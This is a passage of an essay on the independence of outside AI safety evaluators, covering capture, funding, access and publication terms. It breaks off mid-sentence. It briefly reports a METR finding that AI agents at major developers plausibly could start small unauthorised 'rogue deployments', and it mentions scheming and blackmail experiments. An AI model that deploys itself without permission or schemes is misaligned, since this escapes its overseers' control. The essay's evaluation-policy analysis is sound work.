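Relationships matter because people care about the opinion of those they see often. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the productivity of the colleagues standing behind them, unless they rarely shared a shift. Kwak also mentions the American agency that regulated offshore oil, where almost all the inspectors in Louisiana had worked for oil companies on the platforms they now inspected. Some had known the people there all their lives. The agency's offshore division chose to focus on small independent companies rather than the major ones, partly because it knew the major ones better. Comparing how much scrutiny each AI developer gets with how capable its models are is one way to check for something similar in AI.

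Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest when regulators are similar to the people in the industry and have many social connections to them, the industry has high status, the issues are technically complex, and regulators can identify with the industry's social purpose. AI evaluation fits this description closely. The shared purpose is probably stronger than in banking, since many evaluators and developers' safety staff say they are trying to prevent the same disasters.

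Showing that cultural capture has happened is much harder. Regulators always have other possible reasons for a decision, and before the crisis many may simply have been persuaded by respectable economic arguments for free markets. Kwak (2016) fully concedes this problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. The experiments show that identity, status and relationships can influence people, but the participants were playing games for small sums, which is very different from supervising a bank.

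Researchers don't yet agree on what "cultural capture" covers. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, found seven descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms. The review also lists 33 behavioural indicators that should make the idea easier to test. Until someone applies these indicators to AI evaluators, Kwak's channels are better used as a list of things to look for than as an explanation of any particular finding.

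### Reviewers who are close to the authors

The data on scientific peer review are firmer. In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018), Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues studied the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal's reviewers can see the authors' names and are told to judge only whether the science is valid, not how important it is.

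The researchers measured closeness by co-authorship. A reviewer who had published with an author was one step away, one who had published with an author's co-author was two steps away, and everyone else counted as three or more. Scores ran from 1 for "reject" to 4 for "accept".

Close reviewers might give higher scores because editors send them better papers, so the researchers compared reviewers of the same manuscript. Each step closer added about 0.11 points to the score, and the effect looked almost twice as big without that comparison. The researchers' model also predicted that the closest reviewers would recommend rejection 7.1% of the time and the most distant 20.4%.

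Some of this may be people doing favours for their friends, but reviewers two steps away, who had little to gain from favouritism, still gave scores about 0.09 points higher than more distant ones. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the main cause is that scientists close in the network belong to the same "school of thought" and agree about which methods are sound. The gap between one step and two was larger, at 0.14 points, so their data don't rule out favours. The data also don't show whether the close reviewers were too generous or the distant ones too harsh.

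The effect is small compared with ordinary disagreement. Closeness and the reviewers' prominence together explained less than 1% of the variation in scores for the same manuscript. Agreement between reviewers was only 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By a standard calculation, you would need about 220 reviews from each of the closest and most distant groups to have a good chance of detecting the gap between them. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, too few to detect a bias of this size by comparing METR's verdicts with an outsider's.

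*PLOS ONE* also let authors suggest reviewers until 2014. Some reviewers were former co-authors of the people whose papers they reviewed, and authors had suggested more than half of these reviewers. Frontier developers still choose most of the evaluators they work with. The journal's reviewers had an easier job in one respect, because a manuscript is supposed to contain everything a reviewer needs. An AI evaluator often has to ask the developer for evidence and may not know what to ask for.

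If schools of thought are the main cause of deference, barring evaluators who have friends at a developer would solve only part of the problem. An evaluator who knows no one at the company may still have had the same mentors as its staff, and learned from them which risks to take seriously and which tests to find convincing.

### The trade-off between bias and expertise

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied the panels that review applications for medical research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. She measured an applicant's closeness to a panel by how many of its members had cited the applicant's work. Teplitskiy and colleagues report that each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of winning a grant by 2.2%.

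Li also compared the panels' decisions with the quality of applicants' later research. Reviewers were more biased about work in their own area but also better at judging its quality. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial people who knew less could have led to worse decisions.

Suppose two evaluators score how dangerous models are, from 0 to 100. Ines knows the developer well. Her scores are 5 points too low on average, and her random errors have a standard deviation of 10. Oscar is an outsider with no bias, but he knows less, so his random errors have a standard deviation of 15. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation:

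Ines: 5² + 10² = 125

Oscar: 0² + 15² = 225

Ines is more accurate despite her bias. Oscar would be the better choice only if her bias were greater than √(225 − 100), or about 11 points.

Using more evaluators changes the result, because averaging reduces random errors but not a shared bias. If the random errors are unrelated, the average score of *n* people like Ines has a squared error of 25 + 100/*n*, compared with 225/*n* for people like Oscar. These errors are equal with five evaluators, and the outsiders do better with more than five. Few models get close to five full assessments, so expertise is especially valuable in AI evaluation.

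Which mistakes are worse also matters. Suppose a score of 50 or more blocks a model's release, and random errors follow a bell curve. If a model's true score is 60, Ines will wrongly approve it 31% of the time and Oscar 25%. If the true score is 40, Ines will wrongly block it 7% of the time and Oscar 25%. If the two kinds of model are equally common, Ines makes fewer mistakes in total but approves more of the dangerous models.

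A grant panel that favours a familiar project wastes some research money. Approving a dangerous AI model could do much more harm than delaying a safe one. Li's conclusion that expertise narrowly outweighs bias may therefore not hold for AI safety. Nobody knows how biased AI evaluators are or how much their expertise helps. Li could check grant decisions against later research, but there is rarely a comparable way to check a safety judgement.

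Every remedy for insularity involves a trade-off between independence and expertise. Replacing an evaluator after a few years limits how familiar she becomes with the company's staff, but it also loses what she has learned about its systems. A complete outsider may be less biased and still produce a worse assessment. The loss of expertise is likely to be large in AI, where much of the relevant knowledge exists only within the developers.

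### When a leading scientist dies

Deference can also discourage people from entering a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compares their specialised fields with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a leading scientist died, her collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with her published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

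This is better evidence of cause and effect than interviews like Beim's, because the timing of an early death usually has little to do with the state of a research field. It suggests that some outsiders had useful things to contribute but held back while the leader was active. It doesn't show that she kept them out, since they may have assumed that the important questions were taken or expected a cool reception from people who admired her work.

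AI evaluation also has a few prominent people and organisations whose methods newcomers tend to learn. But a biologist with her own laboratory can often move into a neighbouring field without permission, while a new evaluator needs access to models and internal documents that only the developers can give her, so the departure of a leading figure might change much less. The field is also too young for a study of this kind. Researchers might still manage a smaller version when a well-known evaluator moves to other work, by checking whether people from outside the network start publishing in the same area and whether they use different methods.

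### Leaning towards alarm

Evaluators may be too lenient, as discussed so far, but their shared beliefs might also lead them to exaggerate the danger. Many people went into AI safety because they think AI could be catastrophic. Bank supervision is a poor guide to the risk of exaggeration, since examiners seldom take the job because they think banks are dangerous.

The US Environmental Protection Agency may be a closer comparison. People who want to work there often have strong views about protecting the environment, and Kwak suggests they see their role as defending it from industry. Some critics say environmental groups have captured the agency, though others dispute this. Either way, a shared identity can make regulators hostile to an industry as well as sympathetic to it.

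There is some evidence of alarmism in AI evaluation. Scheming research has relied on anecdotes, and one example is the blackmail experiment, whose lead author wanted it to be shocking. Evaluators could also have a financial incentive to alarm people, if frightening results make it easier to raise funds for more evaluations. But METR agreed with Anthropic five times that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, and it lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons when it found an error. It probably would have done neither if it were determined to frighten people.

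Kalkar and colleagues suggest that verification organisations should not decide which risks call for regulation, partly to reduce concerns about ideological capture. That would limit one effect of alarm, but an evaluator could still overstate a risk she had been told to examine.

An evaluator can also be both alarmed and lenient. If she is frightened of AI, she may be grateful to a developer that seems to share her fears. She might then overestimate what its models can do and still accept its word that the safeguards are adequate. She might also be harder on a rival that talks less about safety. These errors wouldn't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different questions and different companies.

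Researchers could look for favouritism by giving evaluators the same risk report under different developers' names and comparing their objections. However, Teplitskiy and colleagues note that experiments hiding authors' names from reviewers have had inconsistent results, and that even small effects are hard to find. Even if the name made no difference, the evaluators might still share the developer's assumptions about which methods are sound.

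Forecasts would be a more direct test of alarm. Suppose an evaluator gives each of 50 possible incidents a 20% chance of happening within a year. About ten should happen if she is well calibrated. Provided the incidents don't share a common cause, she has probably been too alarmed if only two happen and too relaxed if twenty do. This test works only for events common enough to count, so it can't show directly whether she is right about the chance of a catastrophe.

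## Who pays, who grants access and who controls publication

Evaluators with no friends at a developer can still have reasons to please it. The developer may pay them, and it decides whether they see the model, which staff they can question and sometimes what they can publish. A written agreement usually covers payment, access and publication, and several evaluators now publish enough of their terms for outsiders to judge the arrangement.

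### Reading an evaluation agreement

These questions cover the main terms:

1. Who pays the evaluator, and does any of the money depend on what she finds? Free use of the developer's models counts as payment in kind.
2. What can she see? A good answer names the model versions, the documents and the staff she can talk to alone.
3. Who chose the scope, and can she pursue a problem that falls outside it?
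4. What can the developer redact, on what grounds, and can she tell readers about it?
5. Can the developer withdraw partway through, and would anyone find out?
6. What other business does the evaluator or its parent company have with the developer or its competitors?
7. Do the evaluator, its staff or their families own shares in any of these companies?

Access can matter as much as payment, though payment gets most of the attention. A restaurant critic who pays for her own dinner is still in an awkward position if the chef decides whether she can come back.

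Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits on four levels, based partly on how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. At the top level, an auditor could rule out any serious deception. They consider the top two levels impossible for now and place the best current practice at the lowest, so even under a good agreement the evaluator must trust the company a lot. They also want companies and auditors to disclose all financial relationships, and to use standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

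### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a useful example because METR described the terms of its work with the companies in unusual detail. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

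METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. The terms therefore didn't prevent METR from publishing a finding that a company would not welcome.

METR takes no money from AI companies, and it could probably afford to pay for some of the model use they give it for free. But developers don't sell access to unreleased models, so METR would still need the developers' permission however much money it got from donors.

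The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft as a notice a week before the planned publication date, and made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

The weakest term was the right to withdraw. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave for any reason without METR telling anyone. Suppose ten companies join a similar exercise and three have a serious weakness. If two of the three leave after reading their private reports, the public will see one weak company out of eight (12.5%) instead of three out of ten (30%). METR named four participants, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth started and dropped out. METR could keep the right to withdraw and avoid this problem by naming the participants before the work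 begins.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the redacted material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Publishing the number of redactions and the reason for each would have revealed little confidential information.

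METR also disclosed that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

Leaving out weak claims is normal editing. It becomes a bias if flattering claims are held to a lower standard, and METR didn't explain how it treated those. The lack of comparisons between companies is probably a bigger loss. Lawmakers would like to know which company monitors its agents least well, and publishing the answer would give that company a strong reason to improve.

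METR tested the models itself and did not just accept the companies' judgements, so this isn't quite deference as defined earlier. But after forming its own view, METR softened parts of what it told the public. A reader commenting on its post described the underlying problem well: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing all this when nobody could have forced it to.

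### Three policies on money

METR, Apollo and SecureBio have chosen different ways to handle payment.

| | METR | Apollo Research | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from developers | None, but accepts free model use | Charges fair market rates | Asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others |
| Pay that depends on the result | Not applicable | Refuses it | Refuses it |
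| Conflicts of interest | Reduces them where possible and discloses the rest | Removes anyone with a financial interest from that evaluation | Discloses those relevant to the assessment |

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging for evaluations on the grounds that a healthy evaluation industry should pay its evaluators fairly, at least until better funding mechanisms exist. Apollo also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, or expects to evaluate, outside the contracts for that work. A developer therefore can't reward a favourable report with a donation, but it can still offer another contract. How much that matters depends on the share of Apollo's income that comes from its largest customer. An evaluator that gets 60% of its income from one developer would have to lay people off if it lost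 that customer.

SecureBio asks only for the cost of the assessment, so it has less to gain from repeat business, although that cost presumably includes salaries. It discloses in each public report whether it received funding, which is more useful than a general policy because only some assessments are funded.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a test that other evaluators could copy. Staff write down the full details of any conflict and what the conflicted person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable person unconnected to METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading this. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, suggests that METR and its peers would fail this test. He asks how people would feel if BP and Shell's investors funded a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", which funded the inspectors.

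A practical weakness of METR's test is that METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction. Someone who knows a colleague is honest will probably expect strangers to trust her too. METR could show the written details to twenty people who have never heard of the organization and ask for their reactions, which would cost very little.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members are mostly evaluators. It requires that the developer not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. According to SecureBio's summary, it also covers sufficient access, control over methods and analysis, and clear reporting of results. METR used AEF-1 in its Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio has adopted it for all its assessments.

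*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and academic publishing and finds several gaps. One gap is that AEF-1's rule against control covers only the developer under evaluation, so Anthropic could in theory control an evaluator of OpenAI. The evaluator would have to disclose Anthropic's shares but could still do the work. Medical panels are stricter. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

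Bak-Coleman's real example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. He notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It's also hard to predict which way the investment would bias Goodfire, since it might want to please its investor or its new client. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter on embedded evaluators partly addresses such ties. Its signatories want evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, though this would still allow a small investment.

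Bak-Coleman describes an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister and then evaluates that developer, and argues that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal this. The checklist covers staff who currently work for the developer, but not those who recently left it or have a job offer from it.

These are good objections to the standard, but they don't show that any AEF-1 evaluation was wrong. A gap in a disclosure form is not enough to establish Bak-Coleman's claim that the evaluations are "clearly captured". He also points out that the standard is 19 pages long while medical journal editors use about one page, but length is a poor guide because AEF-1 also has to cover access and methods.

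### Shares and recusal

Owning shares in a developer creates an especially direct conflict of interest. Suppose an evaluator used to work for a developer and still has $1 million of its shares. If a critical report lowered the share price by 5%, publishing it would cost her $50,000. She might publish it anyway, but readers would have good reason to wonder whether the shares influenced what she wrote.

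Selling the shares would be the cleanest solution. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that former employees usually can't sell for some time, which makes this difficult for the people who know the developers best. Disclosure warns readers but leaves the incentive in place. Recusing the shareholder from the evaluation removes the incentive but loses their expertise.

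Apollo's recusal rule is stricter than disclosure and may burden a small organisation. To work properly, a recusal rule has to cover the people who edit and approve a report as well as those who run the tests. A manager with shares in the company being evaluated could distort a report more by cutting one paragraph than a junior researcher could in a month of testing. If only a recused colleague understands some technical point, she can answer written questions and the evaluator can publish her answers.

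Recusal doesn't help when the whole organisation has the interest, because nobody is left to do the work.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make the models misbehave and testing their safeguards. Anthropic pays for the work directly, but said in the same announcement that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out this contradiction in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

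The main objection is about Accenture's other work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. On the day of Accenture's appointment, the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers. The joint business group would almost certainly count as significant.

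Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the standard warning from financial audit. The firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, the United States barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

The comparison with Andersen is imperfect because Andersen's consulting income came from Enron itself, while Accenture presumably makes much of its money from other businesses that want help using Anthropic's models. Accenture would then have a stake in those businesses trusting the models, which is still a conflict of interest for a firm that reports on their safety. Nobody has identified an Accenture finding that this conflict distorted, but the work has only just begun.

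Accenture has some advantages. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, and it knows how ordinary companies use AI. Accenture will also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Some signatories of the letter lead evaluators that could compete with Accenture for this work, so a rule against other business suits them, but the rule is still sensible. If Anthropic and Accenture want to keep both relationships, they could at least publish what each is worth.

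### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A dispute over the FrontierMath benchmark in January 2025 showed the problems that can arise when the same contract covers payment, access and secrecy. Epoch AI had announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day in a revised version of its paper.

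In January, an Epoch contractor complained on a public forum that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch agreed that this was a mistake and said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, but that Epoch should have pushed harder for transparency. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems and solutions.

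Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it ran its own test. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the December one, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

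FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, but its lessons also apply to safety evaluations. The mathematicians could not weigh a conflict of interest that nobody had told them about, and readers had to rely on a verbal promise. SecureBio now keeps some tasks that it shares with nobody outside the organization, and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have been trained on them.

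### Who can publish

Anthropic gives its three tiers of evaluators different rights. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval. METR, in the top tier, can also publish without approval and has much better access.

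SecureBio's place in the lowest tier is in tension with its own principles, which give developers no authority to redact results to hide unfavourable findings. A company that can refuse permission to publish a whole report can hide such findings without redacting anything. Anthropic may never use this power against SecureBio, but readers would struggle to find out if it did. SecureBio could make refusals easier to spot by listing every assessment it completes, including those it can't publish.

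METR's rights at Anthropic have improved quickly. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final version and received no payment. CNA reports that under the terms announced in October, METR needs no approval to publish, and Anthropic can ask only for limited redactions, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. METR can also describe what kind of material was redacted and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

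The November assessment of Anthropic's research, which was separate from the embedding programme, shows why that last right matters. METR published an unwelcome conclusion, but Anthropic's redactions left readers little way to check it.

Apollo has accepted tighter limits at OpenAI. Under the terms Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

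One good reason to check what employees say is that a person may be mistaken about a project she barely worked on. But the most valuable thing an employee can tell an evaluator is often something the company would rather not confirm.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared this would lead OpenAI to cut corners on safety.

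OpenAI disputed his account, saying that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It named four of those assessors the following month.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important, and the company can sincerely object to the breach while also disliking what the evaluator learned. Without seeing the messages and the rules in force at the time, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair.

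An employee who isn't sure what she is allowed to discuss with an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator won't know what the employee left out. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. A developer could go further and give every employee a short written rule before an evaluation starts, with examples of what they can discuss and a promise not to punish honest mistakes. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter asked for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, which are difficult to have if the employee is worried about her job.

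### Bias that auditors don't notice

Most conflict-of-interest rules assume that people know when they are being biased. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2010) tested this assumption in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*. Participants played a company's buyer, its seller, or an auditor working for one of them. Everyone had the same information about the company. The auditors gave a public valuation and then a private one, with a financial reward for accuracy in the private one.

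The auditors' private figures still favored the client, even though this could cost the auditors money. If they had slanted their public figures deliberately, their private figures should have been more neutral. The researchers concluded that the participants believed their own biased valuations.

Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein had reported a similar result among professionals in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). They gave 139 auditors five accounting cases. Some auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to judge that its accounts followed the rules, even though no money changed hands.

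Both experiments used invented cases, and the participants had no reputations to protect. Real evaluators have more time, colleagues who check their work and a strong reason to avoid embarrassment. But they also have a much closer relationship with the developer than participants who spent an hour imagining one. Judgements about AI risk leave much room for interpretation, which makes it easier to reach a convenient conclusion without noticing.

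If the bias is unconscious, asking evaluators to be honest won't do much, because they already think they are. Disclosure is also limited, because the reader learns that a conflict exists but not how far to adjust the conclusion. Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator, so that she has no client to favour, is more effective.

### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried that with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the customer.

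With the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years. The rest kept the old one. The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not choose a lenient one.
- Auditors got their pay from a central pool, at a fixed rate that was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements, a process known as back-checking.
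- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The repeat visits showed that about 59% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Auditors under the old system had reported about 7%, and a suspiciously large number of their readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

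The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the plants that had polluted most made the biggest reductions. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment more widely.

This experiment is the best available evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make them more honest, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the changes and measured the pollution themselves. But they introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much pooled payment would have achieved without back-checks or the random assignment of auditors.

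A simple calculation shows why the combination matters. An auditor who cares only about money will slant a report if

*g* × *V* > *c* × *L*

where *g* is how much a kind report raises her chance of getting more work from the client, *V* is the value of that work, *c* is the chance that someone exposes the slant and *L* is what exposure would cost her.

Suppose future work from a client is worth $2 million to an auditor, and a favorable report raises her chance of getting it from 60% to 90%. Her expected gain from slanting the report is 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000. If exposure would cost her $3 million and has a 5% chance of happening, the expected cost is $150,000, so she has a financial reason to slant the report. Back-checks that raise the chance of exposure to 25% would raise the expected cost to $750,000, which is more than she would gain. Random assignment removes the gain, because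 the client no longer decides who gets the next job.

Pooled payment alone changes none of these numbers if the client still chooses the auditor, because the auditor would still need to please the client to get paid.

### Pooled funding for AI evaluation

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025, similar to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. A nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from the industry and civil society, and evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

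The fund would need protection from its biggest contributors. Suppose four developers contribute $50 million, $30 million, $15 million and $5 million. The concentration index used earlier for donors would be 0.365, equivalent to about 2.7 equal contributors. If contributions were voluntary, the largest company could threaten to withdraw half the budget. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would require a law. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum proposal, recommends that no evaluation body depend on a single funder or give companies seats on its board.

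A fund would fix only some of the problems in the cases above. It would have helped with FrontierMath, since it would have had no reason to hide its support or give one developer early access to the answers. It would replace Anthropic's payments to Accenture for evaluation, but the two companies would still have their joint business group. It would have made little difference to METR's Frontier Risk Report, because METR took no company money and softened its report to protect its access. It also wouldn't help an OpenAI employee who is afraid to talk to an evaluator.

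In the calculation, *V* includes access as well as fees, so a donor-funded evaluator still loses something valuable if a developer stops inviting her. A fund would therefore work much better if developers had to accept whichever qualified evaluator it sent, with the access specified in advance. Developers could object on security grounds, but would have to give the reason in writing.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where many firms could do the same measurements. An expert in biological weapons can't stand in for an expert in scheming. But if even two evaluators are qualified for a job, choosing between them at random would stop favorable reports from helping either of them get it.

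Back-checking is also harder. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against a fixed legal limit, but many judgements about AI risk have no such limit and cannot be measured directly. Some parts of an evaluation, such as a test that a model passed 30 times out of 100, are easy to repeat if the developer preserves the exact model and lets a second team run the test. For the rest, a second team could work from the same documents and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

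The other difference is that Gujarat's auditors were commercial firms competing for customers, whereas many AI evaluators took the job because they worry about AI. They probably start out much more honest than the auditors under Gujarat's old system, so an AI fund shouldn't expect an 80% fall in false reports. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because a regulator received the reports and could punish them. Where no regulator receives an AI evaluation, more honest reports may have less effect on what developers do.

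### Whether evaluations mainly serve developers

Some people who are very worried about AI think that better funding and access wouldn't fix the main problem with evaluations. One critic argued on a forum popular with AI safety researchers that evaluations help developers more than the public. Evaluations only prevent harm if somebody has to act on a bad result, the critic said, and they knew of no model that an outside evaluation had ever blocked or delayed. The critic also objected that evaluators have the burden of finding evidence of danger, when developers should have to demonstrate safety, and that evaluators end up helping developers with public relations because they depend on them for access. The critic reported that insiders had privately said they couldn't criticise the companies in public without losing access.

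Other users disagreed. One pointed out that several governments had already passed AI laws, often with help from evaluators. The same user thought that listing ties between people proved little and that the fear of losing access was a much better criticism. Another argued that lawmakers find it easier to require a test if someone already knows how to run it. A third objected that sharing a house nine years earlier was weak evidence of bias.

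In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supports outside assessment in principle but warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

The critic is right that a reassuring evaluation is useful to a developer, and that a reader could mistake "we found no danger" for "this is safe". That is a reason to write conclusions carefully and to give evaluations consequences, but not a good reason to stop testing, because then only the developers would know what their models could do.

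The claim about access is partly true, because METR has admitted that its working relationships affected what it published. The stronger claim, that evaluators lose access if they criticise a developer, doesn't fit METR's experience with Anthropic. METR made its harshest comments about Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, and five months later Anthropic gave it better access than any other evaluator had. That is only one case, and METR is unusually well known. If a developer stopped inviting a smaller evaluator after a critical report, few people outside the two organisations would notice.

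## Job moves and staff turnover

Developers can offer jobs to the people who assess them, and an evaluator who hopes for one may write a different report. Pooled funding could free an evaluation organisation from having to please a developer, but it wouldn't change its staff's career prospects.

People who leave an organisation take knowledge with them, and new staff may notice things their colleagues have stopped noticing. A rule that made it harder for evaluators to move to a developer might improve their incentives but leave fewer people willing to become evaluators.

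### Credit analysts who joined firms they had rated

Researchers call the movement of staff between overseers and the companies they oversee the "revolving door". It could make an overseer lenient, because she doesn't want to offend a future employer, or strict, because catching what others miss shows an employer how good she is.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and their analysts often leave to work at firms they rate. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared the ratings these analysts gave their future employers with ratings from other agencies. Suppose an analyst usually rates a company half a notch higher than the other agencies do, but a full notch higher just before she joins it. The company's finances can't easily explain the extra half notch, because the other agencies would have noticed an improvement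 too.

The study found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they switched jobs, and that those ratings became less informative. It found no evidence that the same analysts inflated other firms' ratings. This supports the view that the hope of a job makes people lenient, but the effect was modest, at about 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings.

Elisabeth Kempf, a finance researcher, found evidence for both views in a study of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. The analysts rated securities that investment banks had put together and sold, and some later went to work for those banks. According to *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), a one-standard-deviation rise in an analyst's chance of getting a job at such a bank made her ratings 38% to 44% more accurate. But the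 analysts who later moved to banks did not outperform their colleagues when they rated their future employers' securities. The prospect of a job seems to have made analysts work harder in general, except where accuracy might have annoyed their future employer.

### Patent examiners

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where many of the examiners who decide whether to grant patents later join the law firms that file the applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality, so examiners couldn't pick easy ones from firms they liked. The researchers could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms,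 so a generally generous examiner would not distort the results.

Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. That is a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate, which averaged 63%.

There is an innocent explanation to rule out. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's generosity to a firm as

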